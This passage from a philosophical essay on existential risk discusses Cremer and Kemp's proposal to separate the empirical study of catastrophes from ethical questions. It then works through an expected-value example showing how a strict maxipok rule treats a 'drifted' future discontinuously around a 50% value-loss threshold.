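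Cremer and Kemp make a similar proposal, which is to separate the study of what could cause catastrophes or extinction from the ethical questions of whether extinction is bad and which forms of society are good. Scientists could then estimate the chance of a pandemic without first agreeing about posthuman life. But the choice of what to study would still reflect values. People fund research on extinction because they think extinction would be bad, and researchers who studied only extinction would be assuming, without argument, that the drift case matters less.

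### What to call the drifted world

The drift case would fall under what Cremer and Kemp call existential ethics, the study of better and worse forms of society. They suggest listing the dystopias that most theories of value reject, as an easier first step than agreeing on humanity's potential. A world that kills disabled infants and everyone who turns sixty is an obvious candidate, and it could be listed without anyone estimating the value of the galaxies.

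On the broad view, whether the drift is an existential catastrophe depends on how much value is lost. If it permanently removes 32% of the future's value, it is not an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold. Suppose one project would reduce the chance of the drift by ten percentage points, and an equally expensive one would remove a 1% risk of extinction. If the future is otherwise worth 100, the first project is worth 3.2 in expectation and the second is worth 1. Someone who follows maxipok strictly will still choose the second, because they count the drifted world as an OK outcome.

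This becomes stranger when the estimated loss changes slightly. The first project is worth 4.9 if the drift would destroy 49% of the future's value, and 5.1 if it would destroy 51%. But a strict follower of maxipok gives the project no credit at 49%, and at 51% gives it as much credit as removing a 10% risk of extinction, which would be worth 10.
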